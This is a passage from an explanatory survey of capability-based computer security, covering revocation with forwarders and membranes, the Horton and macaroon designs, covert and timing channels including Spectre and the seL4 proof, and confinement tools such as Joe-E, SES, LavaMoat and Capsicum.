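Strictly speaking, Alice has revoked only the access that Bob's capability used to provide, since Bob still has the capability.

The method also covers anyone Bob passed the access to. Bob never had a direct reference to Carol, so he could give Ted only F. When Alice tells R to stop, Bob and Ted lose access together, even if Alice has never heard of Ted. The third wish therefore doesn't depend on the first.

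Redell wanted every distributor in a chain to have this power, not just the original owner. He had in mind a commercial computer service whose customers could rent out programs and data, and whose tenants could sublet them. Bob can put a second pair of forwarders between himself and Ted. Suppose that Alice has also given Dana a separate forwarder for Carol, and that Dana has passed it to Ted unchanged. Ted then has two routes to Carol:

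| Action | Bob's access | Dana's access | Ted's route through Bob | Ted's route through Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice shuts off Bob's forwarder | ends | continues | ends | continues |
| Bob shuts off Ted's forwarder | continues | continues | ends | continues |
| Alice shuts off Dana's forwarder | continues | ends | continues | ends |

A list of who may use Carol could not make these distinctions. If Alice removed Ted's name because she had fallen out with Bob, Ted would also lose the access he got from Dana. To avoid this, Alice would have to know how everyone got their access, which Redell considered completely unreasonable.

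Redell published his method 27 years before Chander and colleagues called revocation infeasible. The CAP-III system later used Redell's method, and Cohen and Jefferson described a revocation mechanism in Hydra. Miller and colleagues argue that the belief that revocation is infeasible persists because people compare capabilities to door keys. In that model a door is not a subject, so nothing can stand in for it and pass messages through to it. Miller and Shapiro blame analyses that consider only who holds references to what and ignore what the code of F and R does.

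Redell noted that if Carol is a segment of memory, calling a forwarder for each access may take much longer than the access itself. Bob would also have to access Carol differently, since a program reads a segment with a memory instruction but has to call a forwarder. The method therefore works best where programs do everything by sending messages. For other systems, Redell proposed that the kernel follow the chain of forwarders itself and allow only the rights that every link allows. A distributor could then reduce someone's write access to read-only instead of revoking it.

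Karger, quoted by Miller and colleagues, suggested that hardware could store where each chain ends, which would make most uses fast. KeyKOS and EROS both use this optimization.

If Alice shared Carol without forwarders, her remaining option is to revoke everyone's access at once. Redell describes systems in which an object's owner can change its internal identifier, which makes every existing capability for it useless. The owner gets a new capability and has to give access again to everyone who should still have it.

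### Membranes

A forwarder controls only the reference it stands in for. If the picture folder replies to the photo editor with a reference to a holiday photo, a simple forwarder passes that reference on unchanged. When the user later shuts off the forwarder, the editor loses access to the folder but keeps access to the photo, including any later changes to it.

A membrane solves this by wrapping every reference that crosses the boundary between the editor and the folder:

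1. The editor asks the wrapped folder for the photo.
2. The folder replies with a direct reference to the photo.
3. The membrane keeps the direct reference, creates a new forwarder for the photo, and gives the editor the forwarder.
4. If the editor uses the photo to reach its album, the membrane wraps the album too.
5. When the user shuts off the membrane, all of these forwarders stop at once.

The membrane has to wrap references going in as well as those coming out. The editor might send the folder a reference to a progress window, so that the folder can report how much it has loaded. If the membrane passed that reference through unwrapped, the folder could send the window a message containing a direct reference to a photo, and the editor would then have a reference that no switch controlled. If the membrane wraps the window, the message has to cross the membrane, which wraps the photo too.

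References sometimes come back to the side they started from. When the editor sends the folder a request to delete the holiday photo, the request contains the photo's forwarder. The membrane replaces the forwarder with the original reference, so the folder can match it against its own list.

The membrane protects the user only if it is the only connection between the two sides. If the editor and the folder both hold an unwrapped reference to a third program that passes references along, the folder can send photos to the editor without going through the membrane.

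Neither a forwarder nor a membrane can recover data that the editor has already read. Numbers and text cross a membrane as plain copies, so an editor that saved the contents of every photo still has them after the user withdraws its access. The user has to assume that the editor, and any program it helped, kept everything they could read. Revocation is more effective against damage because it prevents further changes, but it does not undo the changes the editor has already made.

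### Recording who is responsible

To revoke access after somebody causes damage, the owner has to know whose access to revoke. Miller, Donnelley and Karp illustrate this with a wiki in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007). Untrusted users can change pages but can only read the history, so an administrator can restore a damaged page and suspend whoever vandalized it. With access control lists, the system tags each change with a user's name, but a capability works for whoever presents it, so the message the page receives doesn't identify the sender.

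Since at least 1987, when Gligor and colleagues published an analysis for the National Computer Security Center, critics had argued that capabilities don't record who is responsible for each request. Miller, Donnelley and Karp described this criticism as still unrefuted. They answered it with a protocol called Horton, which records who is responsible without changing the programs at either end.

Let Alice, Bob and Carol now be people who don't trust one another, each running programs of their own. Horton puts two objects on every connection between them. A proxy on the sender's side carries the name of the person who provides the service, and a stub on the receiver's side carries the name of the person who makes the requests. Alice already has such connections to Bob and Carol. When one of her programs sends Bob's program a reference to Carol's wiki page, the following happens:

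1. Alice's proxy for Bob intercepts the message and asks Carol's stub for Alice to create a new stub for Bob.
2. Carol's side creates the stub, labels it with Bob's name, wraps it so that only Bob can open it, and returns it to Alice's proxy.
3. Alice's proxy sends the wrapped stub to Bob with the original message.
4. Bob's side unwraps the stub and creates a proxy labelled with Carol's name.
5. Bob's program receives this proxy and uses it as if it were the page.

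Carol can now log Bob's requests under Bob's name. If he vandalizes the page, she shuts off his stub, and Alice keeps her access. If the page is unreliable, Bob knows Carol is at fault and can shut off his proxy.

The wrapping prevents two kinds of fraud. If Alice could open the package, she could use the new stub herself, and Carol would blame Bob for what Alice did. Carol could prevent this with a digital box that only Bob can open, but Alice could then build her own stub, put it in such a box, and claim it came from Carol. Bob would then blame Carol for Alice's bad service.

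Horton therefore makes both sides prove who they are by opening a box that nobody else can open. Carol's box, which only Bob can open, contains a function that he can call to request the stub, instead of the stub itself. Bob opens the box, creates a second function to receive the stub, and seals it in a box that only Carol can open. He passes this box to Carol's function. Her code opens it and uses Bob's function to deliver the stub.

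Alice can ignore the Horton protocol and lend Bob her own access to the page. Carol's log will then show Alice's name for everything Bob does, so Alice has a reason to introduce him through the protocol instead. Similarly, if Bob relays requests for Ted, Horton cannot detect Ted, but it holds Bob responsible for those requests. An access-control-list system has the same limitation, since its log would also show only Bob's name.

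The identities in Horton are cryptographic keys or their equivalent, not people, so "Bob" might be another name that Alice uses. Miller, Donnelley and Karp say Carol should blame Bob instead of Alice only once she knows the two are independent. They also leave open how two parties make their first secure connection. Their protocol needs Carol to take part whenever Alice introduces somebody.

Some critics want to know who could have used a resource, not only who did. In the discussion with Leichter, one complaint was that in a capability system, "without significant help from the system", you can't tell who could have read a file. A defender cited Horton in reply, but this is only a partial answer, because Carol can list everyone for whom she has created a stub but not those who borrowed access or used a proxy.

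Miller (2009) wrote on a web standards mailing list that, as far as he could tell, no one had replied in the scientific literature to the Horton paper or the refutations it cites. Adam Barth, a security researcher, had said that the list was the wrong place to settle the dispute, and Miller challenged him to cite any replies. Miller attributed the lack of replies to "ignorance and avoidance", so it is weak evidence that the other side had no answer.

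Karp later wrote in the mailing-list thread *A thought on principals* (2025) that assigning responsibility is more direct when capabilities are certificates instead of object references.

### Weakening a token without asking the issuer

Web services usually control access with secret strings, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in. Like password capabilities, these strings work for anyone who obtains a copy. To pass on only part of its access, a program holding such a string must normally act as a proxy or ask the service to issue a string that grants less. In *Macaroons*, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) designed a token that its holder can restrict without a proxy or the service's help.

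A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short value. Only someone with the key can calculate the value, and nobody can work backwards from the value to the key.

In one of their examples, a storage service keeps data in numbered chunks. It has a secret key K and issues a token with a random identifier n, which gives access to every chunk. The holder wants to let another program read chunks 100 to 500 and do nothing else, so she adds two caveats:

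| Token | Text that the holder can see | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Original | n | s₀ = HMAC(K, n) |
| With one caveat | n; chunk ∈ {100..500} | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunk ∈ {100..500}") |
| With two caveats | n; chunk ∈ {100..500}; operation == read | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation == read") |

Each signature is the key for calculating the next one, so the holder doesn't need K to add a caveat. She uses the signature in her token instead. She then gives the other program the visible text and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁.

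That program sends the token with each request. The service uses n to find K, repeats the three calculations, and compares the result with s₂. If they match, it checks the request against both caveats. A request to read chunk 235 succeeds. A request to write chunk 235 fails the second caveat, and a request to read chunk 600 fails the first.

If the program deletes "operation == read" from the token so that it can write, the service will check the token against the signature s₁. The program has only s₂, and to get s₁ it would have to recover an HMAC key from its output. Changing the range of chunks is just as hard, because the program would need s₀. It can add a third caveat by using s₂ as the key, but a looser one such as "chunk ∈ {1..1000}" gives it no extra access, since every caveat must hold.

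The protection works only if the giver withholds the earlier tokens. If she also sends the original, even by mistake, the caveats on the weaker copy make no difference.

A caveat can also restrict who uses the token. The simplest kind requires requests to come from a particular network address. Birgisson and colleagues also let a caveat require proof from another service. For example, a web forum that stores files with the storage service can give a user a token that works only if a login service confirms that he is Bob. The forum creates a new key for this caveat and encrypts one copy for the login service and another for the storage service. After Bob logs in, the login service uses the key to create a second macaroon, which Bob sends with the first. The storage service can check this proof without any relationship with the login service and without learning Bob's name.

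If Ted steals the forum's token, he cannot use it without proof that Bob is logged in. The caveat restricts the use of copied tokens, but it does not stop Bob from acting as a proxy by fetching the file and sending it to Ted.

The proof from the login service can expire after a few seconds, which lets the forum withdraw access. Once Bob logs out, he cannot get a new proof, and the token stops working. If the storage service keeps the keys in a database, it can also revoke a token directly by deleting the entry for n. This disables every weaker token derived from the original, much as shutting off Alice's revoker cuts off everyone who received access through Bob.

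Macaroons are fast to compute. On the processor that Birgisson and colleagues used, one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, while a signature with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458. But only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires K and anyone with K could rewrite the caveats. Birgisson and colleagues also describe a public-key version that others can check, but it takes more computation.

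Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. He also describes how to combine them with OAuth, a widely used protocol for giving one web service access to another. Fields that OAuth tokens already use, such as the expiry time, can serve as caveats. If a holder adds an earlier expiry time to a token, the service applies the earlier one.

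## Can data be contained as well as authority?

A program that can read a secret and write to anything outside itself can leak the secret without passing a capability to anyone. The tax program does this when it copies the income records into the return. So proving that no other program can get a capability for the records doesn't prove that their contents are safe.

### What references show about data

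Restricting references can contain data in some cases. Miller and Shapiro point out that objects affect one another only through messages sent along references. If no path of references connects the tax program to the network, even through a shared file, nothing the program writes or sends can reach the network.

When a path does exist, the references show only that data could travel along it. Bishop gives the example of somebody showing a user a document that he has no right to read. The user now has the information, but the graph of rights hasn't changed. Analysts can add a dashed line for each path that information could take, but they can't tell from the graph whether any has passed. Bishop assumes that all the information that could have passed has done so.

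That assumption is safe, but it doesn't help the user much. An ordinary tax return and one with her bank statements hidden in it take the same path to her accountant. Somebody has to examine the contents to tell them apart, and a secret may look nothing like the original after a program has summarized or encoded it. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* gives the standard example of a message hidden in the two lowest-order bits of each pixel in a picture, where nobody would notice the change. A photo editor could hide about three megabytes this way in one 12-megapixel photo.

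A system that uses labels doesn't have to recognize a secret, because it marks everything a program writes after reading the secret. Capabilities don't mark data this way. A capability for the income records always leads to those records, but once a program copies a number from them into a message, nothing connects the number to the file it came from.

### Lampson's three kinds of leak

Lampson sorted his examples of leaks into three kinds and suggested how to block each one:

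| Kind of channel | Example | Lampson's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The service creates a temporary file and lets its owner read it | The operating system finds and controls every kind of storage it provides |
| Legitimate | The service encodes data in the bill, which its owner has to see | The customer determines the bill |
| Covert | The service varies the load it puts on the machine | The operating system makes the load match what the customer specified |

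Lampson compared letting a customer determine her own bill to an ordinary purchase order. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the total, and the vendor can refuse the job. A simpler alternative is to restrict the bill's form so that it can carry only a few bits or tens of bits of information.

Matching the load would reduce performance more, since the operating system might have to slow the program down or generate unneeded disk activity. Lampson thought a customer might prefer to accept some leakage and limit its rate. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

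Lampson used "covert" only for channels that nobody intended for communication. Later researchers widened the term to include storage channels, and they usually divide covert channels into storage and timing channels. A file that two programs share is an overt channel because the system provides it for passing data. If one program signals another by filling the disk, it uses a covert storage channel, because nobody meant programs to communicate that way.

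### Signalling through a lock or a full disk

Lampson's best example of an unexpected storage channel needs only permission to read. Suppose the operating system never lets one program read a file while another has it open for writing. The tax program may read three files that its maker can write, named `data`, `sendclock` and `receiveclock`. It can send a bit to a program the maker is running at the same time:

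1. To send a 1, the tax program opens `data`. To send a 0, it leaves `data` closed.
2. The tax program opens `sendclock` to signal that the bit is ready.
3. The maker's program keeps trying to open `sendclock` for writing. When the system refuses, it tries `data`. A refusal means 1 and success means 0.
4. The maker's program opens `receiveclock` to acknowledge the bit.
5. The tax program finds that it can't open `receiveclock`, so it closes `sendclock` and `data`. The maker's program then closes `receiveclock`, and they start on the next bit.

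The tax program never writes anything, but it could still leak data if a file's owner can notice when the program reads the file. The KeyKOS factory treats certain read-only capabilities as harmless, which is correct only if the owner cannot notice such reads. Lampson's remedy gives the confined program a private copy as soon as anyone else tries to write to the file, so the writer can proceed without any sign that someone was reading.

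Millen learned about a similar channel at a meeting on an experimental security kernel. He had just proved mathematically that the kernel satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model, which contains the two rules for classified information. The kernel's designer explained that a program with high clearance could use up the disk quota, and a program with low clearance could detect this. Millen found it "profoundly disturbing". His proof could be correct even though the channel existed, because the model's rules covered reading and writing but not running out of disk space.

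The capability literature has the same gap. In a footnote to *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro write that models, specifications and correct programs deal only with overt causation, and they set covert and side channels aside. Calculations of how access can spread also leave these channels out. The take-grant rules, for instance, don't cover a program that signals another by filling the disk. These results remain valid, but they cover only the overt part of Lampson's problem.

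Fixing bugs does not usually close a covert channel. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, such a channel is typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* gives the example of a server with a queue of limited length. If programs at different levels can add and remove requests, one can fill the queue and another can notice that it is full. The server is behaving correctly, so its designer has to change the design, for example by giving each level its own queue.

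Capability systems offer a convenient way to prevent programs from leaking information through memory allocation. In the seL4 microkernel, a program can create new objects only from memory for which it holds a capability. If two programs receive separate supplies of memory at the start, neither can tell when the other runs out.

### Signalling through time

Lampson's load channel doesn't require the sender and receiver to share a file. The tax program computes heavily for a second to send a 1 and waits for a second to send a 0, while the maker's program times its own work. Other programs on the machine add noise to these timings, but the sender can use an error-correcting code. Lampson noted that some code will get the data through reliably however small the tax program's effect on the timings is, provided it isn't zero.

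The processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, provides a faster channel. The receiver fills the cache with its own data and waits while the sender runs. To send a 1, the sender reads enough memory to push the receiver's data out. The receiver then reads its data again and records a 1 if the read is slow.

*Security Fundamentals* (Heiser, 2019) says that access control can deal with storage channels but not timing channels. An access-control system can stop a program from writing a file, but it cannot control how long a permitted operation takes. Heiser also lists physical channels such as power draw, sound, and temperature. A program might, for example, signal by changing the speed of a fan.

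Covert channels matter when a program is malicious but its users are trustworthy. People with a clearance have little use for them, since they can repeat what they have read. Millen described covert channels as hard to exploit, because a Trojan horse has to find the secret, encode it and send it slowly to a cooperating program without setting off alarms. He reports that when Bob Morris was asked at a workshop whether anyone malicious had ever tried, Morris answered "Yes." Millen gives no details of a case, so this is evidence that such attacks have happened but not that they are common.

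### What a slow channel can carry

The harm from a covert channel depends on how fast it is and how small the secret is. At one bit a second, a 256-bit cryptographic key takes 256 seconds to leak, while a gigabyte, which is eight billion bits, takes about 250 years.

| Secret | 1 bit per second | 100 bits per second | 1,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | about 4 minutes | under 3 seconds | about a quarter of a second |
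| 10 kilobytes of income records | about 22 hours | about 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte of photos | about 250 years | about 2.5 years | about 3 months |

The Orange Book, the United States government's criteria for secure computer systems, suggested treating 100 bits per second as a high rate because many terminals ran at that speed. Millen mocked this standard in 1999. He wrote that hardware channels of thousands of bits per second were nearly unavoidable, and that even one bit per second would not keep a 512-bit key secret for long. Slowing a channel to that rate therefore protects large files such as photos, but not a short secret such as a key.

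A covert channel out of a partitioned capability system can carry data but not access, because a capability in such a system is not itself a short secret. Even if the tax program signalled every bit of its capability for the income records, the receiver could not use those bits to access the records.

In a password capability system, anyone who obtains a leaked capability string gains the access it grants. Mossop and Pose (2005), in *Covert Channel Analysis of the Password-Capability System*, studied one such operating system and concluded that its protections work only if it has no covert channels. They outlined how to eliminate all the channels they found. *Information Leakage and Capability Forgery in a Capability-Based Operating System Kernel* (2006) later reported that the system's mechanisms leaked information that an attacker could use.

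A partitioned system has the same weakness wherever its programs handle secrets that grant access to something outside it. If the user gives the tax program her bank password, the kernel treats the password as ordinary data, and anyone who receives those few bytes can use her account. References between machines are also vulnerable. The E language protects them with cryptography, which Miller and Shapiro acknowledge is somewhat weaker than protection within a single machine.

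A two-way covert channel can also extend authority without moving a capability. If the maker can signal to the tax program, he can tell it when to corrupt the return, which lets him control an effect that the kernel never gave him permission to cause. But the program could already have corrupted the return by itself, so the channel doesn't increase the total damage the program can do.

### The seL4 information-flow proof

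seL4 has been proved to enforce integrity, which limits what a program can change. In 2013, Murray, Klein and colleagues published a proof that it also limits what a program can learn through overt channels and many covert storage channels. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C, and a computer checked every step. They assumed that all software running after startup is malicious, works together, and knows the system's code and configuration.

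The proof divides the machine into partitions, each containing some programs and their memory. Suppose data may pass from a Low partition to a High partition but not back. Let s and t be two states of the machine that are identical in everything Low can observe, although High holds a different secret in each. Write this as s ∼ t. If the machine takes one step from each state, reaching s′ and t′, then

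s ∼ t ⟹ s′ ∼ t′

The same holds after any number of steps. Low's programs therefore observe the same thing whichever secret High holds, so they get no information about it. Researchers call this property noninterference. It prevents High from leaking a summary or an encoding of the secret as well as an exact copy, because any message from High that depended on the secret would make the two states differ in a way Low could observe.

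The theorem applies only if the operator configures the kernel in a restricted way:

- Partitions take turns in a fixed order, and each turn has a fixed length. The choice of which partition runs next therefore never depends on what any partition does.
- The operator disables every interrupt except the timer's. Programs that control devices have to check them repeatedly instead of waiting for a signal.
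- No device may use direct memory access (DMA), which lets hardware read and write memory without the processor.
- Partitions cannot exchange capabilities, and the communication channels between them stay as they were at startup.

Within a partition, programs can create objects, pass capabilities and send messages as usual. A partition can contain a full copy of Linux. Between partitions, programs can use shared memory and a simple notification that carries information one way. Ordinary synchronous messages make the sender wait until the receiver is ready. This lets information flow back to the sender, so the policy has to treat these messages as a two-way channel.

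Murray, Klein and colleagues found that one of the channels in seL4 came from the capability mechanism itself. seL4 destroys an object when the last capability for it is deleted, so a program that deleted its own capability could observe whether another partition still had one. This surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. To avoid the problem, they had the setup program keep a spare copy of every capability that crosses between partitions, in a place no partition can reach, so that no partition can delete the last one.

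The team found other possible channels by looking for choices that the kernel's specification left open. If the specification allows two outcomes and a program can see which one occurs, the kernel's code might use a secret to choose between them. The team therefore had to remove every choice that a program could observe. This took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months, almost as much as the security proof itself.

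The proof does not cover timing. Its model includes the timer's ticks, but not how long an instruction takes or whether data is in the cache. Murray, Klein and colleagues name two timing channels that certainly exist in seL4. One uses the cache, and the other arises when a program makes a system call just before its turn ends. The kernel finishes the call before switching, so the next partition starts late and can measure the delay.

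The operator could close the second channel by refusing system calls near the end of each turn, if she knew how long the slowest call could take. Klein, Andronick and colleagues list an analysis of the kernel's worst-case execution time among the later work on seL4. But according to the 2013 paper, nobody can guarantee the absence of timing channels in general on ordinary modern hardware, and the best an operator can expect is to reduce the rate at which they leak information, according to the risk.

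### Slowing or removing timing channels

Millen describes some of the older methods. One, "fuzzy time", adds small random errors to the system clock to make time harder to measure. Another system had a setting that lengthened every system call by a chosen number of milliseconds. An operator could raise the setting to reduce the channel's rate as far as she liked, but this would also slow down legitimate programs.

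Reliable delivery creates a channel back down even when a system is supposed to send data only upwards. If Alice has low clearance and sends a file to Bob, who has high clearance, she needs to know that it arrived, but Bob can send her a message by choosing when to acknowledge each part. The Data Pump, from the U.S. Naval Research Laboratory, reduces this channel by delaying the acknowledgements by random amounts.

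Other methods separate the programs' use of the hardware. Cock analysed two in his dissertation on preventing leakage. In cache colouring, the kernel gives two partitions regions of main memory that map to different parts of the cache, so neither can push the other's data out. Instruction-based scheduling ends a program's turn after a fixed number of instructions instead of a fixed time, so a slow read doesn't change how far the program gets. Cock found that the effectiveness of both methods depended strongly on subtle features of the hardware, so a method that works on one processor may not work on another.

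Meltdown and Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, showed how much can depend on such features. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and starting on them early. This is called speculative execution. In a typical Spectre attack, it leaks a secret as follows:

1. A program checks whether a position lies inside a list before reading that position.
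2. An attacker supplies valid positions until the processor learns to expect the check to succeed.
3. The attacker then supplies a position outside the list, where a secret is stored.
4. The processor guesses that the check will succeed, reads the secret, and uses its value to choose another piece of memory to load.
5. The processor discovers its mistake and discards the results, but the loaded memory stays in the cache.
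6. The attacker times several reads. The fast one reveals which piece the processor loaded, and so reveals the secret.

The program's check is correct, and the attacker never gets a reference to the secret. This attack can work even if the victim program isn't malicious, whereas the earlier examples needed a Trojan horse that could already read the secret and was written to send it. Miller, in *A Taxonomy of Security Issues for understanding language-based security and modularity*, calls this a side channel and reserves "covert channel" for intentional leaks by the sender. He adds that perfect protection against side channels is no easier than against covert channels, because a program may do by accident anything it could do on purpose.

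Speculative-execution attacks are a particular problem for systems that use a programming language to keep objects apart. Such a system may run the photo editor and its plug-in in a single process, separated only by the language's rules. According to Miller, Meltdown and Spectre leak more within a process than between processes. A plug-in might therefore obtain the contents of an object it cannot call.

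Object-capability systems are better at controlling access than at keeping data secret. Miller's principle is that integrity should never depend on confidentiality. A JavaScript program cannot forge a reference even if it knows exactly how the machine arranges objects in memory, so an attacker who reads that memory gets data but no new references. His extreme example is the Ethereum blockchain, whose programs can keep no secrets because all their computation is public, yet they control who may spend what. This kind of control can stop a plug-in from deleting a user's photos even if the plug-in finds a way to read them.

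### Withholding clocks

Spectre's last step requires a clock. Designers had considered controlling the time a program can see since at least 1975. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe a paper in which Steven Lipner discussed giving each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activities. It was unclear whether this could work, because users can also perceive time outside the system. Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seemed to reduce performance unreasonably.

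Miller proposes a narrower version for programs that don't need a clock. SES, a form of JavaScript that follows the object-capability model, does not by default give code `Date.now()`, which reads the clock, or `Math.random()`, which produces unpredictable numbers. Code can reach the network, the user or the clock only through objects it receives, so whoever loads the code can withhold them.

Suppose the photo editor uses a library that turns compressed files into pixels. The library receives a file, returns the pixels and stops. Without a clock or any other source of changing information, its result depends only on its code and the file. The processor may still leave traces of a password in the cache, but the traces cannot affect the result, so the library cannot read them. Miller concludes that such code cannot read any timing channel, including those used by Meltdown and Spectre, however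 much the sender leaks. The library can still learn fixed facts, such as which version of JavaScript it is running on.

Miller's argument is sound as long as the library has no other way to measure time. His essay includes a public challenge to steal a secret from SES code through a deliberately strong side channel, but it reports no results.

Removing `Date.now()` alone does not stop the library from measuring time. If the library shares a variable with a second program that keeps adding one to it, it can use the variable as a clock. It can also use a message that arrives from outside every second, or the order in which two other programs reply. The loader has to withhold all of these, which is practical for an image decoder or a parser. Miller accepts that it isn't practical for most whole applications, which have to interact with users and networks.

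The method also works only on the receiving side. The tax program doesn't need a clock to send a secret, since it can vary its running time by doing more or less work. To stop the leak, the user would have to withhold clocks from every program on the machine that might receive her data this way, including any from the maker. She would also have to be careful about when results leave the machine. If the return goes out by mail as soon as the program finishes, anyone who knows when she started it can work out how long it took.

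## Can ordinary software meet the conditions of the model?

The argument that separate groups of objects stay separate lists four ways to get a reference and shows that none of them can join the groups. Most programming languages and operating systems offer other ways as well. The argument therefore applies to real software only under four conditions:

- Code cannot forge a reference, for example by turning a number into one.
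- An object's private state stays private, so other code can affect it only by sending the object a message.
- Programs share no changeable data that they can reach without a reference.
- Every effect on the outside world, such as opening a file or connecting to the network, requires a reference.

If a photo editor's plug-in deletes the user's pictures by guessing the name of their folder, the fourth condition has failed, and the argument does not apply to that machine. A better language or kernel would prevent this. It would not prevent a tax program from hiding the income records in the return that the user mails. This can happen even when all four conditions hold, and it is a limit of the model itself, because the user allowed information to leave by that path.

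KeyKOS and EROS met the conditions because their designers started from them. Most software runs on systems whose designers did not.

### How one variable joins two groups

In Java, a static field is a variable that belongs to a class instead of to any particular object. Any code that can name the class can use the field. Suppose a Java program contains a photo editor, which holds a reference to the picture folder, and an uploader, which holds a network connection. Neither can reach the other, and no third object can reach both. The program also contains this class:

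`class Shared { static Object slot; }`

The two objects can now communicate:

1. The editor runs `Shared.slot = pictureFolder;`
2. The uploader runs `Object found = Shared.slot;`
3. The uploader uses its new reference to read the pictures and sends them over the network.

Before the first step, a graph of the objects' references would have had two separate groups. The static field provided a fifth way to get a reference, and the editor could just as easily have left a number or a message in it.

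Java's `final` keyword stops code from assigning a new value to a field, but if the field contains a list, the editor can still add the folder to the list and the uploader can retrieve it. The list and everything reachable from it must be unchangeable too. A static field that holds a fixed tax rate is harmless because no code can store anything in it.

### Joe-E, a restricted version of Java

*Joe-E* (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010) defines a subset of Java that meets all four conditions. A verifier checks each source file and reports an error if the file uses a forbidden feature. Code that passes is still ordinary Java and runs with the standard tools.

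| Condition | Java feature that breaks it | Joe-E's rule |
|---|---|---|
| No forged references | Native methods, which can ignore Java's safety rules | Programmers may not define them |
| Private state stays private | Reflection, which can override the `private` marking on a field | Code may not use that part of reflection |
| No shared changeable data | Static fields | Each must be final and hold only immutable data |
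| Outside effects need a reference | `new File("name")`, which reaches any file by its name | Code may not call it |

Joe-E also closes some less obvious leaks. Suppose Alice calls Bob, who passes a secret capability to Chuck. Chuck then throws an exception, Java's way of reporting a problem, with the capability stored inside it. If Bob doesn't catch the exception, it reaches Alice, who can take the capability out. A reviewer who read only Bob's code would not anticipate this leak. Joe-E prevents it by requiring exceptions to be immutable, so they cannot carry capabilities.

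An attacker could also make the program run out of memory while an object is halfway through updating itself, then catch the error and exploit the inconsistent object. Joe-E prevents this by not letting any code run after such an error.

Java's standard library caused more trouble than the language. Mettler and colleagues had to decide, method by method, what Joe-E code could safely call, which they call taming. For example, the `getParentFile()` method of Java's `File` objects returns the enclosing folder. A plug-in with a capability for one photo could call this method repeatedly until it reached the top of the disk, so Joe-E removes the method.

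Another constructor opens a named file inside a given folder, which is a good way to limit access. But if the caller passes `null` instead of a folder, Java treats the name as a path from the top of the disk. Joe-E replaces this constructor with a version that first checks for `null`.

One wrong decision of this kind can undo the containment. A security review of the equivalent list for E, the earlier object-capability language, found several methods that its designers had allowed by mistake. Mettler and colleagues thought they might have made similar mistakes and called taming "a substantial weakness in our approach".

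The verifier does most of its checking before a program runs, so most of the extra effort falls on programmers. Mettler and colleagues describe two applications. One was an existing library for reading web pages, originally more than 10,000 lines of Java, which they had converted to Joe-E. The other was the Waterken web server, which had about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 of unrestricted Java. A reviewer has to treat those 4,000 lines like any other Java, because they could break any of the rules in the table.

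The restrictions caused them no serious problems, but they already knew how to design with capabilities. They expected other programmers to need training, and they did not aim to make existing Java code easy to convert.

With Joe-E, a user could safely add a plug-in by an unknown author to her photo editor. If the plug-in is immutable, and the editor gives it only the bytes of an image file and accepts only a bitmap back, the worst it can do to her data is decode the image wrongly. It cannot keep data from one image while decoding the next. It can still run forever or use up the computer's memory, because Joe-E does not limit computation.

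### Caja and LavaMoat

Google's Caja project rewrote third-party JavaScript into a safe form, so that a website could embed a stranger's program and choose what that program could access. According to *Google Caja*, an account by one of the project's developers, Google used it for a while in Apps Script to confine user-supplied scripts.

Google archived Caja on January 31, 2021. Google explained in its notice that nobody had actively kept the project up to date with web security research, and that its engineers and outside researchers had reported several vulnerabilities as a result.

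Caja had to control the browser's representation of the page as well as the language. That representation was a large set of connected features that kept changing, and any new feature could let a program get around the restrictions. Caja's end is therefore evidence that the model's conditions are hard to maintain, rather than that the model is wrong. It still counts against proposals to add object capabilities to a platform that somebody else controls, because the next browser update may break a condition that holds now.

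Part of the work survived in SES, also known as Hardened JavaScript. JavaScript programs share built-in objects such as `Array`, and any code can normally change them. A malicious package could replace the function that adds an item to a list, and the new function would receive every item that other packages added. SES freezes the built-in objects, which closes this route much as Joe-E's rule about static fields does.

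LavaMoat, a set of tools made by the developers of the MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet, uses SES to limit what each package in an application can access. A policy file lists the parts of the platform that each package may use, such as the network or the contents of the web page. LavaMoat can generate this file itself, so developers don't have to rewrite their applications.

Packages need such limits because developers usually don't know what most of them do. Van Cutsem's slides, *designing least authority javascript apps*, quote an estimate that the average package on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages, brings in 79 others. OtterSec's *How to survive supply-chain attacks* points out that a minor utility normally has the same permissions as the developer's own code.

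In September 2025, attackers used a phishing email to take over accounts on npm and published malicious versions of 18 packages, including `chalk`, which colours text. The packages together had more than two billion downloads a week, according to Anant, Cejuela and colleagues in *How Cloudflare's client-side security made the npm supply chain attack a non-event*. The malicious code stole cryptocurrency from people who used the affected sites. A package that colours text does not need access to the network or a user's wallet, so a policy that granted only the access it needed would have withheld both.

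MetaMask's software kit, which developers build into their own websites, did bring in one of the malicious packages. An advisory on Vulners, *MetaMask SDK indirectly exposed*, warned developers who had installed the kit during a two-and-a-half-hour window on September 8 and then deployed their applications. LavaMoat restricts packages only in applications whose developers have set it up.

Malware in a dependency can still compromise an application that uses LavaMoat, although OtterSec claims that it "cannot compromise the application". A package that only formats text needs no access to anything, yet it can insert a malicious script that runs when the application displays the text. A package that legitimately handles both passwords and the network can send the passwords out. A policy generated from a package's code also permits whatever that code already does, so a developer who regenerates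 it after a malicious update has to read the changes.

One of LavaMoat's developers said in 2025 that MetaMask used it in production to protect about 300 million users. This is good evidence that a large application can work under such restrictions, but it doesn't show how many attacks the restrictions have stopped.

### Capsicum and WASI

Unix systems have a different problem, because their access rules were designed mainly to protect users from one another. As *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques* (2017) explains, neither ordinary file permissions nor access control lists provide adequate support for confining an application. Capsicum, which is part of FreeBSD, adds an operating-system mode in which a program loses its ambient authority. A program that unpacks compressed files could use it like this:

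1. The program opens the compressed file and an output file, and receives a file descriptor for each.
2. It limits the first descriptor to reading and the second to writing.
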